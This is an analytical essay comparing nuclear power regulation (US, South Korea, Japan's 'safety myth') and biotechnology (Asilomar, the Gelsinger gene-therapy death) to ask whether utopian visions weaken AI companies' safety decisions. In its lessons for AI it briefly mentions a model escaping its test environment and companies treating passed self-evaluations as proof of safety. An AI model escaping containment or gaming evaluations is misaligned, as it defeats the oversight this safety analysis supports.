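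Barkett's version is harder to test, because companies would also act alike if one shared vision had created their shared incentives. The order of events would help separate the two explanations, since belief should come before the money if Barkett is right. Studying an industry such as nuclear power would also help, because governments paid much of the early cost and different countries imagined different futures.

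## Nuclear power and whether a vision matters apart from money

In 1957 an American business symposium concluded that nuclear power was unlikely to bring quick profits for another ten years, but the government pushed it forward anyway. This makes nuclear power a good test of whether visions matter apart from money, because in its early years money was mostly a reason to go slowly. Historians can also study the reasons officials gave one another at the time, which nobody can yet do for most AI companies.

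### Two countries with different visions

Jasanoff and Kim's *Containing the Atom* compares the United States with South Korea, which bought reactors from the American company Westinghouse. The American government presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that could run out of control and had to be contained. South Korea's leaders imagined "atoms for development". In 1972 the military ruler Park Chung Hee issued an authoritarian constitution to stay in office longer, and it included a new article on promoting science and technology for the national economy.

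The American entries in the table come from Walker and Wellock's *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (2010), and the South Korean entries come from Jasanoff and Kim.

| | United States | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on liability for an accident | $560 million (1957) | $6.2 million (1975) |
| After Three Mile Island (1979) | A pause in licensing, then new rules on operator training, inspectors and evacuation plans | Newspapers asked whether the country's own plants were safe, but the accident passed for a minor malfunction |
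| After Chernobyl (1986) | 78% of people in one poll opposed building more plants | Two planned reactors became a political issue in 1988, and a ministry invited international experts to check them |
| Response to protest | Public hearings and court cases; two states refused to help plan evacuations | A foundation to reassure the public (1992); later, a promise of $300 million to the region that took nuclear waste |

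These responses fit the two visions. Three Mile Island, where about half of a reactor's core melted, led American officials to control the technology more tightly. South Korean officials mostly treated public alarm as the problem, and even the international safety check was meant to calm the public. The idea of atoms for development also appealed to some opponents of nuclear power. Many South Korean activists who opposed it at home welcomed a plan to supply reactors to North Korea, because they hoped the plan would ease tension and hardship.

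But the two countries differed in much more than their visions. South Korea was a dictatorship in 1979, so its citizens had far less chance to contest a plant than Americans did. Money may also explain where South Korea put its plants. *The contested politics of the Asian atom* (Park and Sovacool, 2023) starts from the idea that nuclear facilities end up in remote and economically marginal places, which have more reason to accept compensation.

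The American vision also did less to slow construction than the table suggests. Utilities placed their last orders for new plants in 1978, before the accident at Three Mile Island, so the accident can't have started the halt in orders. After the pause, the regulator gave full-power licences to more than 40 reactors in nine years. The accident affected how Americans ran their plants much more than whether they finished those already under construction.

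Comparing countries therefore shows that visions and safety choices go together, but not which produced which. Individual decisions within one country are better evidence.

### A promise the industry didn't believe

The most famous nuclear utopia came from Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency that both promoted and regulated American nuclear power. In 1954 Strauss told science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". They would know famine only from history and live far longer, "as disease yields and man comes to understand what causes him to age". Amodei's list of benefits seventy years later is similar.

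Strauss almost certainly meant the fission reactors that utilities were about to build, though his defenders have argued that he was thinking of fusion, which was still a secret programme. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, the agency's historian Thomas Wellock finds nothing in Strauss's papers to support the fusion reading. When reporters asked Strauss days after the speech about commercial power from "atomic piles", meaning fission reactors, he repeated the prediction and said the day might be "close at hand". When he revealed the fusion programme in 1955, he called fusion power a very long-range prospect. He was speaking for himself in the prediction, however, and had told the science writers that "a serious governmental body ought not to indulge in predictions".

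The power industry was embarrassed. One utility president called the phrase a myth, because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill, and the magazine *Electrical World* called it a delusion. The industry can't have taken risks because of a vision it rejected. The vision didn't make Strauss want to build as fast as possible either. In June 1956, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Development of Atom Power*, he attacked proposals in Congress for a large government building programme and said the United States was "not engaged in a kilowatt race". He wanted private companies to do the building, though they were in less of a hurry than Congress.

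### The programme that couldn't wait

A less colourful vision had much more influence. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made a commercial nuclear industry a national goal and required the AEC both to encourage the industry and to protect the public from its hazards. Walker and Wellock attribute the urgency mainly to the Cold War. Officials feared that the Soviet Union would win a "nuclear power race" and the accompanying prestige. They also wanted to show that the technology behind the hydrogen bomb could do some good.

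This goal affected how AEC officials thought about safety rules. In 1955 Commissioner Willard Libby said the great hazard was that "this great benefit to mankind will be killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". Libby did care about accidents, and the AEC's leaders knew that a bad one could destroy the industry, but he treated losing the benefit as the main danger. People who say that delaying AI causes deaths now reason the same way.

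The AEC soon had to choose between the goal and the advice of its outside safety experts. In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, an advanced type that makes new fuel as it runs, within 30 miles of Detroit. The expert panel reported that there wasn't enough information to be sure the reactor could operate there without endangering the public. The AEC's staff were more optimistic because the utilities had agreed to run tests. In August the commissioners voted three to one to grant a conditional construction permit.

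Commissioner Harold Vance explained the majority's reasons during the discussion. "We are doing something that we ordinarily would not do," he said, since the commission would normally want to be satisfied about safety first. But waiting "might delay a very important program". Vance also thought the chances of resolving the safety questions were very good, and the utilities would still need a separate licence to operate the reactor.

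Here an official said, as he made the decision, that the goal justified relaxing the usual safety standard. We lack that kind of evidence for AI companies. It is less clear why the programme mattered so much to the commissioners. Congress was threatening to make the AEC build reactors itself if private companies didn't hurry, and Strauss wanted to prove that they would. He had agreed to attend the groundbreaking before the commission approved the permit. Thomas Murray, the one commissioner who voted no, had himself warned about the nuclear power race in 1953, so believing in a race with the Soviet Union evidently didn't oblige anyone to overlook a safety report.

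Walker and Wellock conclude that the AEC's "vision of an advanced technology plant" outweighed its experts' doubts. AEC officials found it easier to assume that someone would solve the safety problems than that anyone would build the reactors. Both historians worked for the agency that replaced the AEC, which might incline them to criticise the AEC, but they also defend its staff as careful and conscientious.

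### Who would pay for an accident

Private companies, unlike the AEC, were unwilling to proceed without knowing the risk. In its 1957 study WASH-740, Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a severe reactor accident could cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of property damage. The AEC polled experts and put the chance of such an accident at roughly one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure (Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*).

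Insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor. General Electric told Congress that without government insurance it would stop work on a plant it was building in Illinois. Consolidated Edison said it would finish its plant near New York but not load the fuel. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of August 1957, which added $500 million of government cover. Senator Clinton Anderson chose that figure rather arbitrarily, to avoid promising the industry unlimited cover. The total of $560 million was 8% of the damage in Brookhaven's worst case.

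The companies apparently didn't think the promised benefits were worth risking their survival. They went ahead once the public had taken on much of the risk. Jasanoff and Kim, in *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and National Energy Policies*, describe this as the usual American approach to energy, which privatises the benefits and nationalises the risks.

The act also improved oversight, because Anderson was angry about the Detroit permit. It made the expert panel a permanent legal body, required it to publish its reports on licence applications, and required public hearings on every reactor. The AEC disliked these reforms but accepted them because it wanted the insurance.

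### Bigger reactors and an unpublished study

In the 1960s, financial incentives shifted in favor of nuclear power. In 1963, General Electric offered to build a complete 515-megawatt plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed $66 million. It expected to lose money on the plant but hoped to create a market. Westinghouse made similar offers, and together the two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars. But orders rose from four reactors in 1965 to 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967.

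Manufacturers also increased the size of reactors much faster than anyone gained experience running them. They were designing plants of up to 1,000 megawatts when those in operation produced 200 or less. By the time Oyster Creek started up in 1969, the AEC had issued construction permits for 38 larger reactors. A *Book review* on the forum LessWrong compares this to aircraft makers going straight from the First World War to 100-seat airliners. Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about half, while its caseload rose by about 600%.

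Price competition explains this growth well enough without a utopian vision. Utilities had been enlarging coal plants in the same way since the early 1950s, without any promise that coal would end famine. Larger plants promised cheaper electricity, and new agreements to share power made any surplus easier to sell. Concern about air pollution also made nuclear power attractive. General Electric was making an ordinary commercial bet on future sales.

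The AEC's handling of bad news is harder to explain. In 1964 Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked for an update of WASH-740. The AEC hoped the update would be more reassuring, but the new estimates were much worse because reactors had grown. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives them as 45,000 deaths and $17 billion of damage.

The AEC then tried to show such an accident was very unlikely. One contractor, working from very little data, could say only that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of reactor operation. With 1,000 reactors, that could mean up to two a year. Another method put the odds for each reactor between one in 100 million and one in ten thousand trillion per year. Even the highest of those odds meant about one accident in 100 million years of operation. The AEC's staff decided the estimates were useless,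 and the AEC didn't publish the update.

WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, says the AEC feared more opposition to new plants and released the update only in 1973, after a freedom of information request. Wellock also reports that the AEC refused to give the update to critics, though he says its existence wasn't a secret. An agency devoted to a vision and a company protecting its sales would both have had reason to hide those figures, so we can't infer the motive from the concealment alone.

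### Emergency cooling and the end of the AEC

The clearest American case of a vision harming safety involves the Atomic Energy Commission's research budget. In 1966 experts realised that a melted core from one of the new, larger reactors might break through the containment building, until then the last barrier protecting the public. Safety now depended on emergency cooling systems that would flood the core with water before it could melt. These systems had been tested very little, but an industry group said that "a major meltdown would not be permitted to occur".

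The AEC had planned a special test reactor to find out more. Over the objections of its safety staff and expert panel, it took money from that project and other safety work on the reactors utilities were already building, and spent it on developing the fast breeder. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the AEC for most of the 1960s, called the breeder a national priority that could provide "an essentially unlimited energy supply". The AEC had no profits to make from breeders. Weak management and design changes also delayed the test reactor, so the vision wasn't the only cause.

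In small preliminary tests in late 1970 and early 1971, about 90% of the emergency water escaped through the break without reaching the model core. The core was nine inches long, compared with 12 feet in a real reactor, and the model was too different to prove that the real systems would fail, but nobody had predicted the result. At first the AEC kept the tests even from the Joint Committee. In this case it had both commercial and visionary reasons to stay silent, because utilities were short of power and wanted faster licensing, and Seaborg was seeking President Nixon's support for the breeder.

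After news of the tests got out, the AEC had to hold hearings on emergency cooling. They began in early 1972, lasted 135 days and produced over 22,000 pages of transcript. The final rule made small but important changes to the cooling requirements. The hearings also exposed disagreements among the AEC's own experts, and opponents accused the agency of silencing a dissenting staff member.

In 1974 Congress split the AEC in two, giving regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Critics had complained for years that the AEC regulated the same industry it promoted. But Nixon had asked for a new agency because he wanted to license plants faster after the Arab oil embargo. So the reform that best fits the American idea of responsible containment came partly from a wish to build more plants.

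Separating the two jobs did not prevent a serious accident either. At Three Mile Island, four years after the NRC began work, a valve stuck open, and the operators misread the situation and cut the emergency cooling to a trickle. General Electric, which sold reactors, had correctly warned in the 1960s that the AEC, then the regulator, was overlooking small mishaps that could grow into serious accidents.

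The separation may not last either. Nuclear News' *The transformation of the NRC* describes 2025 as a year of unusually large changes to the agency's mandate and its relationship with the executive branch. The Energy Innovation Reform Project reported in July 2026 that the government had told the NRC to overhaul its licensing rules as part of an effort to build more reactors.

### Japan's safety myth

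Japan is the hardest case to explain by money alone. In March 2011 a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, run by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Many Japanese had believed that a severe accident could not happen in their country, a belief now known as the safety myth. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concluded in 2015 that this assumption was a major reason Japan was unprepared.

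*The sacred and profane of Japan's nuclear safety myth* (Saito, 2021) describes the precautions that Japan neglected under the belief that its nuclear plants were safe. Regulators had only partly adopted the layers of protection that the IAEA recommended in 1996, and the government ignored a 2007 IAEA mission's advice to prepare better for emergencies. No independent body had approved plans to evacuate the areas around the plants. The chairman of Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission testified in 2012 that "it was a fundamental mistake not to consider a severe accident", and that Japan's inspections relied on thirty-year-old technical knowledge.

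The belief made preparation seem unnecessary, and also awkward, because officials who have told the public that a disaster can't happen will find it hard to ask them to practise for one. *Japan's Disastrous "Safety Myth"* argues that denying the risk held back crisis planning, despite warnings such as a fire at the Monju breeder reactor in 1995. A later inquiry by the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026) describes "homework style" regulation, in which the regulator sets tasks and treats an operator that completes them as safe. The operator then has little reason to look for anything the regulator left out. The alternative is to give the operator a goal, such as protecting residents in an accident, and make it work out how to achieve it.

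The usual explanation for this is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it should control. The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (2012), appointed by Japan's parliament, held 900 hours of hearings. According to Banks, in *The Fukushima accident*, it concluded that the disaster "could and should have been foreseen and prevented". Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* says the commission found capture in the relationship between TEPCO and its regulator. The World Socialist Web Site (2012) quotes the commission as writing that regulators and operators had put their organisations' interests before public safety and decided that the reactors "will not be stopped".

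The commission also blamed Japanese culture, so heavily that World Nuclear News' *Fukushima a disaster 'Made in Japan'* (2012) described culture as the main cause. The commission was one of four that first investigated the disaster, and *Lessons From Fukushima* notes that the founders of each expected the others to be biased. Even so, the finding of regulatory capture is more useful than blaming culture, because it identifies people who gained from weak rules.

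Saito accepts that money mattered. Power companies funded politicians, advertised in the press, paid for academic research and gave jobs to retired officials. But he argues that money can't be the whole explanation, because the vision came first. Japanese politicians took up nuclear power in early 1954, when the country still ran largely on hydroelectricity and a commercial reactor was far off. That March, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and a petition against nuclear weapons gathered more than 30 million signatures within a year. Many Japanese concluded that the only country to have suffered atomic attack had a duty to use the atom for peace. In Saito's account, people came to see military use as evil and dangerous, and they believed civilian use was safe because it was good.

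Second, he argues that the belief partly survived the disaster. Poor evacuation planning had contributed to the deaths of hundreds of frail people in 2011. Yet even after Japan created a new regulator in 2012, the government didn't include approval of evacuation plans in its safety policy until March 2015.

The argument from timing is convincing about how the vision began. Nobody was getting rich from Japanese reactors in 1954, although the American government was promoting civilian nuclear power abroad for Cold War reasons. The argument is less convincing about why the belief lasted until 2011, because by then a rich industry had strong reasons to sustain it.

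The evacuation argument is weaker than it looks, because evacuation plans can be very expensive for an operator if they give local governments a way to block a plant. Otherwise, operators who cared only about money would be expected to accept planning early, since writing a plan costs far less than rebuilding a plant. The American rules introduced after Three Mile Island made such blocking possible, and New York and Massachusetts tried to stop two plants by refusing to help with the planning. A Japanese government that wanted its reactors running again had a similar reason to leave evacuation out.

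Fukazawa (2011), in *The Japanese Myth of Nuclear Power Plant Safety*, reverses the order of events. Fukazawa thinks a myth of safety was inevitable because Japan built one plant after another, from the top down, in a country with frequent earthquakes. On that account, officials decided to build and then needed people to believe the plants were safe. The American industry's confidence that nobody would permit a meltdown also shows that such a belief can grow without a national mission of peace.

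Saito acknowledges that other countries had similar beliefs, but thinks Japan's was stronger because it was part of how the country saw itself after the war. The best evidence for this is that the belief survived Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and a fatal 1999 accident at Tōkaimura in Japan. Yet the United States also tightened its emergency planning only after a serious accident at one of its own power plants. Most plausibly, the vision made the claim of safety unusually hard to question, and the industry's money kept people from questioning it. Saito has shown that money alone is not a full explanation, but not how much difference the vision made.

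### What carries over to AI companies

Strauss's speech had little effect on safety, but the goal in the 1954 act influenced permits and budgets for twenty years. Researchers who want to know whether Altman's or Amodei's vision affects safety should therefore spend less time on the essays and more on charters, launch plans and research budgets. The AEC's breeder reactor suggests looking for a company that takes people or computing power from the safety of its current models to build the next one sooner.

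Like the AEC, an AI company with its own safety framework both promotes a technology and judges its dangers. The Detroit permit shows how this can go wrong even when officials take doubts about safety seriously. The commissioners assumed that researchers would resolve the doubts in time and let construction begin. A law requiring the expert panel to publish its reports improved matters, and a company could do something similar by publishing its outside testers' objections before a launch.

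Reactor designers had to extrapolate from small plants to large ones, and AI developers face a similar problem when they train a model larger than any before it. AI developers can test the finished model, though, whereas reactor designers were not going to melt a full-sized core as a test. However, a company can run thousands of copies of a faulty model, while a faulty reactor stays in one place.

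The Japanese case applies less well to AI companies. Amodei talks openly about the chance of catastrophe, so Anthropic doesn't have to pretend that disaster is impossible and can prepare for one. The safety myth is a better warning about narrower assurances, such as a claim that a model can't escape its test environment. Homework-style regulation is a closer parallel, because a company can easily start treating a pass on its own evaluations as proof that a model is safe.

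Nuclear power and AI differ most in who needed persuading. American utilities hesitated, and the government had to offer them research, free use of fuel and insurance before most would build reactors. The frontier AI companies now have eager investors and enormous bills, so they are closer to General Electric in 1966 than to the AEC in 1954. OpenAI in 2015, with a mission and nothing to sell, was closer to the AEC. If AI follows the same course as nuclear power, its founders' visions probably influenced safety most in those early years, before much money was at stake.

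## Biotechnology and whether promised benefits change how risk is judged

When Harold Vance voted to let the Detroit reactor go ahead, he believed that the programme was important and that researchers would probably resolve the safety questions. These should be separate judgements, because a programme's importance doesn't affect whether its reactor is safe. In experiments, though, people who hear that a technology brings large benefits tend to judge it less dangerous. If the same happens inside AI companies, a utopian vision could weaken a safety decision without anyone there agreeing to accept more danger.

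### The affect heuristic

Risk and benefit tend to rise together in the real world, because people mostly ban or abandon things that are both dangerous and useless. Yet people tend to judge riskier things as less beneficial. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) explains this as a mental shortcut in which people judge both the risks and the benefits of something from their overall good or bad feeling about it.

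To test this, they asked just over 200 students at the University of Oregon to rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on 10-point scales. The students then read a short text about each technology and rated it again. Each group's texts described only high benefits, low benefits, high risks or low risks. The high-benefit text on nuclear power promised almost unlimited electricity and a more prosperous nation, much as Glenn Seaborg had, and did not mention accidents.

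On average, the students changed both their risk and benefit ratings, although someone who judged the two separately would have changed only the one the text addressed. Those who read that nuclear power was safe lowered their risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61, but they also raised their benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text did not mention benefits. Across the 12 combinations of text and technology, changes in the rating the text addressed had a correlation of −0.75 with changes in the other rating.

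The effect is less dependable than that figure suggests, because each of the 12 points is a group average. Individual students responded to a text as intended only half the time. When they did, their other rating moved in the predicted direction in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved the opposite way in 23%.

A smaller experiment by Finucane and colleagues suggests that time pressure strengthens the inverse link between perceived risk and perceived benefit. They had 54 Australian students rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as pesticides and air travel, and gave half of them about five seconds for each rating. The average correlation between an item's risk and benefit ratings was −0.37 for the hurried students and −0.12 for the others. Safety staff at a company racing to launch a model have far more than five seconds, but they may still have too little time to judge risk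 and benefit separately.

A much larger study replicated the main result. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, gave the same texts to 1,552 people, half in the United States and half in Britain, and found correlations of −0.87 and −0.84. The table gives the average change in the rating that each text did not address.

| What people read | Effect on the other rating (10-point scale) |
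|---|---|
| Benefits are high | Risk fell by 0.62 |
| Benefits are low | Risk fell by 0.14 |
| Risks are high | Benefit fell by 1.01 |
| Risks are low | Benefit rose by 0.74 |

The low-benefit text was the exception, because it was expected to make the technologies seem riskier and didn't. Casting doubt on a technology's benefits may therefore not make it look more dangerous, even though promising benefits seems to make it look safer. That is a problem for critics such as O'Sullivan, who hope that people will take AI's dangers more seriously once they stop believing in the utopia.

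Neither experiment proves that feelings are the cause. Efendic and colleagues note that people may simply take "risky" to mean bad and "beneficial" to mean good. If so, the effect might disappear when a company asks its staff for a more exact judgment, such as the probability that a model will help someone make a weapon. A shift of 0.62 points on a rating scale also can't be converted into a percentage-point change in the estimated probability of catastrophe.

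Still, if the effect does carry over to such estimates, it undermines the calculations of acceptable risk by Bostrom and Jones, because a benefit would favour launching both directly and by making people underestimate the risk.

### Opinions about AI

The people in these experiments were students and members of the public, and none of them was judging something they had built. AI developers know much more about their models, which might protect them from the effect, but they also have much stronger feelings about their models, which might make it worse.

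*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include heads of AI companies and their critics. Of 209 conclusions about whether AI threatens human existence, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect, and much less in their values.

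Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when he gave his interview, and Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do today. They disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. So LeCun thinks the risk of extinction is low, and he doesn't argue that the benefits are worth a high one.

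The affect heuristic would produce this pattern, but it would also appear if LeCun had first reasoned that the danger was small and become an optimist as a result. Koçak and colleagues analyse what speakers say and make no claim about why they say it. They also sort conclusions by attitude to the risk rather than by how much benefit the speaker expects, so their results don't show how the two are related.

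Amodei puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25%, which makes him a clear exception to any simple rule that people who expect great benefits from a technology see little risk in it. His estimate doesn't refute the affect heuristic, which describes a tendency, and he might have given a higher figure if he were less hopeful. But it does show that people can hold a utopian vision and a frightening estimate at the same time, as biologists did in the 1970s when they acted on their fear.

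### The biologists who stopped

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His group would then put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, heard of the plan and telephoned to object. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed the step involving *E. coli*.

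Some of his colleagues thought the possible benefits justified taking risks. At a conference on tumour viruses in January 1973, Francis Black of Yale said that anyone serious about controlling cancer should accept some risk. He said five or ten deaths "might be a small price" compared with the number of people the research could save. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, was less willing to accept those deaths. He replied that the victims might have nothing to do with the research and would have no share in the fame.

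Black's remark is rare evidence of a scientist telling colleagues that a hoped-for cure justified deaths. He was making the same kind of argument as Bostrom, but with a handful of lives at stake instead of everyone's. He wasn't using the affect heuristic, because he didn't claim that the viruses were safe.

By the summer of 1973, biologists could cut DNA with a new enzyme and quite easily join pieces from different species to make what is called recombinant DNA. Cobb (2025) writes in *Money and murder* that researchers were excited that bacteria might make drugs such as insulin, but also terrified of accidentally creating new diseases. In July 1974, eleven of them, led by Berg, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two types of experiment.

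In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists to postpone two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. They admitted they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and accepted that scientists would have to postpone or even abandon worthwhile work.

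The signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had pioneered the technique and could have gained a great deal by continuing their research while others waited. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, this was the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science, and everyone observed it.

### The rules from Asilomar

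The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume. David Baltimore opened the meeting by telling them that it was more important to discuss the hazards than the benefits. The organisers had also asked participants to play down the benefits, though one working group began its report with them anyway. This emphasis was a sensible precaution, whatever the organisers' reasons, because hopes for the research could have distorted estimates of its danger.

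The scientists agreed that most of the work should go ahead, with precautions matched to each experiment's estimated risk. The table is based on the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*.

| Level | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
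| Low risk | Joining DNA from harmless bacteria that don't normally exchange genes | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, staff-only access, safety cabinets for work that produces a fine spray |
| Moderate risk | Putting DNA from animal viruses, or unexamined DNA from mammals and birds, into bacteria | Gloves, lower air pressure inside the laboratory, bacteria that can barely multiply outside it |
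| High risk | Work that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers on leaving, filtered or incinerated exhaust air, weakened bacteria that have passed rigorous tests |
| Deferred | DNA from highly dangerous microbes, toxin genes, or batches of more than 10 litres that could make harmful products | No available precautions were good enough |

The most original part of the rules was the use of weakened bacteria. If the microbes couldn't survive outside the laboratory, an accident would matter much less, and researchers could do more experiments safely. The rules were also meant to be strictest at the start and to change as scientists learned more. AI companies' safety frameworks have similar graded rules.

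Self-interest as well as public spirit led the scientists to agree. Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, called for an end to the pause without the strict categories of risk that one working group had proposed. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, demanded to know what had changed in six months. On the last evening, a panel of lawyers described how courts might hold scientists liable for an accident and how government agencies might take over the rules. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to unite and show that they could finish what they had begun. The next day, only four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, voted against the organisers' statement.

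The day after the conference, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The rules weren't substantially relaxed until the end of 1978. None of the feared disasters had happened by 1991, but Fredrickson argues that this shouldn't affect how people judge the conference, because the scientists couldn't have known it at the time. For the same reason, the benefits that followed shouldn't affect that judgment either.

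### The risks the scientists left out

J. Benjamin Hurlbut, who studies the history of science, is critical of Asilomar's legacy. In *Taking responsibility* (2025), he argues that self-regulation may have protected scientists' independence for a while but eventually bred distrust. Asilomar's admirers, by contrast, think it proved that scientists can govern themselves.

Hurlbut had made much of this case ten years earlier in *CRISPR Democracy*, written with Sheila Jasanoff and Krishanu Saha and published in Issues in Science and Technology. *CRISPR Democracy* argues that the biologists reduced risk to the question they knew best, whether a dangerous organism might escape from a laboratory. The organisers kept ethics and the deliberate misuse of the technology off the agenda. The scientists also left out the deliberate release of modified organisms, because they felt unable to assess the risks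 reliably, and ignored patents and the effects on farmers. When companies later began selling genetically modified crops, people fought over many of these questions in courts, fields and trade disputes.

The critics also object that the people who wrote the rules had the most to gain from lenient ones. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." Sixteen journalists attended the conference, but they had to agree to publish nothing until it ended. An activist group, Science for the People, sent an open letter asking for the pause to continue until the public had a say, but the participants never formally discussed the letter.

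Hurlbut and his co-authors go too far when they write that the difference between laboratory and industrial scale did not enter the discussion. The scientists deferred harmful experiments above 10 litres, and their summary warned that serious problems might arise when industry, medicine and agriculture used the technique on a large scale, though they left those problems for later. The narrow agenda also had some merit, since 150 people had less than four days to agree and barely managed it.

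Even so, the criticism matters for AI, because the biologists were careful about one kind of harm while taking for granted that the research should continue. Amodei could cite Asilomar as an example of the care he recommends, since the scientists accepted restrictions on their own work to prevent an accident. Barkett could also cite it, because they left little room for anyone to ask whether the future they were protecting was the right one.

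### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

By the 1990s recombinant DNA had led to gene therapy, in which doctors use modified viruses to carry working genes into a patient's cells. WHYY's *In clinical trials, the fate of Jesse Gelsinger echoes still* describes the talk of a "cure-all" for devastating diseases. James Wilson, a leading researcher in the field, directed the Institute for Human Gene Therapy at the University of Pennsylvania. His team was working on a disorder that stops the liver from processing ammonia and can be fatal, especially in babies.

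Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Arizona, had a form of this disorder. It had put him in a coma three times, but he was managing it with a restricted diet and large quantities of medicine, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Clinical Trials Put on Hold at Gene-Therapy Lab*. Such treatment is hard to keep up and only partly effective (Steinbrook, 2008), so patients had good reason to want something better. But the trial Gelsinger joined tested safety. In September 1999 the team injected a modified cold virus into his liver, and four days later he died of lung and organ failure.

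The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical trials in the United States, suspended all the institute's gene therapy studies after a two-month investigation. The agency found "numerous serious deficiencies" in how the institute had monitored the trial. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Govt suspends U gene therapy research* (2000) reports allegations that researchers lied to patients about the risks, changed the trial's procedures without telling the FDA, and enrolled ineligible people.

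Live Science's *A tragic gene therapy death that stalled the field for a decade* reports that Gelsinger's liver was working too poorly, and his ammonia level was too high, when he entered the trial. Earlier participants had suffered serious side effects, and the team hadn't told the patients that laboratory animals had died after higher doses. Wilson owned stock in Genovo, the company developing the therapy, and stood to gain millions if it worked.

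The university disputed some of the charges. In March 2000, its officials said they were disappointed that the FDA seemed to have discounted several of the institute's responses, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *FDA rips into Penn gene study* (2000). The institute admitted failing to document a "limited number" of lapses on time, but The Pennsylvania Gazette's *IHGT Gets Another Warning from FDA* reports that the agency didn't believe they were isolated. In its *Notice of Opportunity for Hearing (NOOH)* (2002), the FDA accused Wilson of having "repeatedly and deliberately violated federal regulations" and moved to bar him from testing experimental drugs. It had already found his written explanation inadequate, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Wilson's explanation rejected*.

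### How much the hope of a cure explains

The FDA's charges concern what the researchers did, and their motives are much harder to establish. Late paperwork and unreported changes to a trial can come from poor management, even if no one hopes to cure a disease. Belief in the treatment might explain the researchers' silence about the animal deaths, which they could have dismissed because the doses were higher. But worry about finding volunteers, or about the value of their stock, would also have given them reason to keep quiet.

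Money is least convincing as an explanation for enrolling Gelsinger. Anyone who hoped to profit from the therapy should have wanted the healthiest eligible volunteers, because a death could ruin its prospects. It seems more likely that the team underestimated the danger. Hope may have contributed, as the affect heuristic predicts, but so may the survival of all 17 people treated before him.

The experiments on the affect heuristic may apply more to the patients than to the researchers. Like the students in Oregon, the patients had to judge an unfamiliar technology from what others told them. They had heard a great deal about what gene therapy might do, but the team had told them nothing about the dead animals. Informed consent is meant to let patients weigh the dangers for themselves, which they can't do if the researchers leave out a danger because they think it's unimportant.

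### Why similar hopes went with caution and with laxity

Both groups of scientists hoped to cure disease, so hope alone can't explain why one stopped and the other broke the rules. A cure may be harder to delay when it seems close. In 1975 recombinant DNA had no practical use yet, whereas Wilson's team had a particular treatment for patients it knew.

The two cases also differed in who could stop the work and when. Berg's colleagues knew what he was planning and could object before he did it. Once they agreed to pause, everyone paused, so nobody fell behind a rival by stopping. The FDA had much stronger legal powers than scientists who had signed a letter, but it depended on the Pennsylvania team to report problems, and it suspended the trials only after someone had died.

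An accident with recombinant DNA would probably have reached laboratory workers first, while in the gene therapy trial the patients bore the physical risk. But the threat of lawsuits and legislation probably did more to make biologists careful than the risk to their own health did. Fredrickson describes how the same generation had handled viruses on open tables and sucked cultures into pipettes by mouth, with only a plug of cotton to protect them.

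The most surprising difference is that scientists were more cautious at Asilomar, where the hazards were hypothetical, than at Pennsylvania, where the trial continued after animals had died and people had fallen ill. It mattered who knew about the dangers. Biologists argued about the possible dangers of recombinant DNA in journals and in front of reporters, while the patients at Pennsylvania didn't know about the animal deaths.

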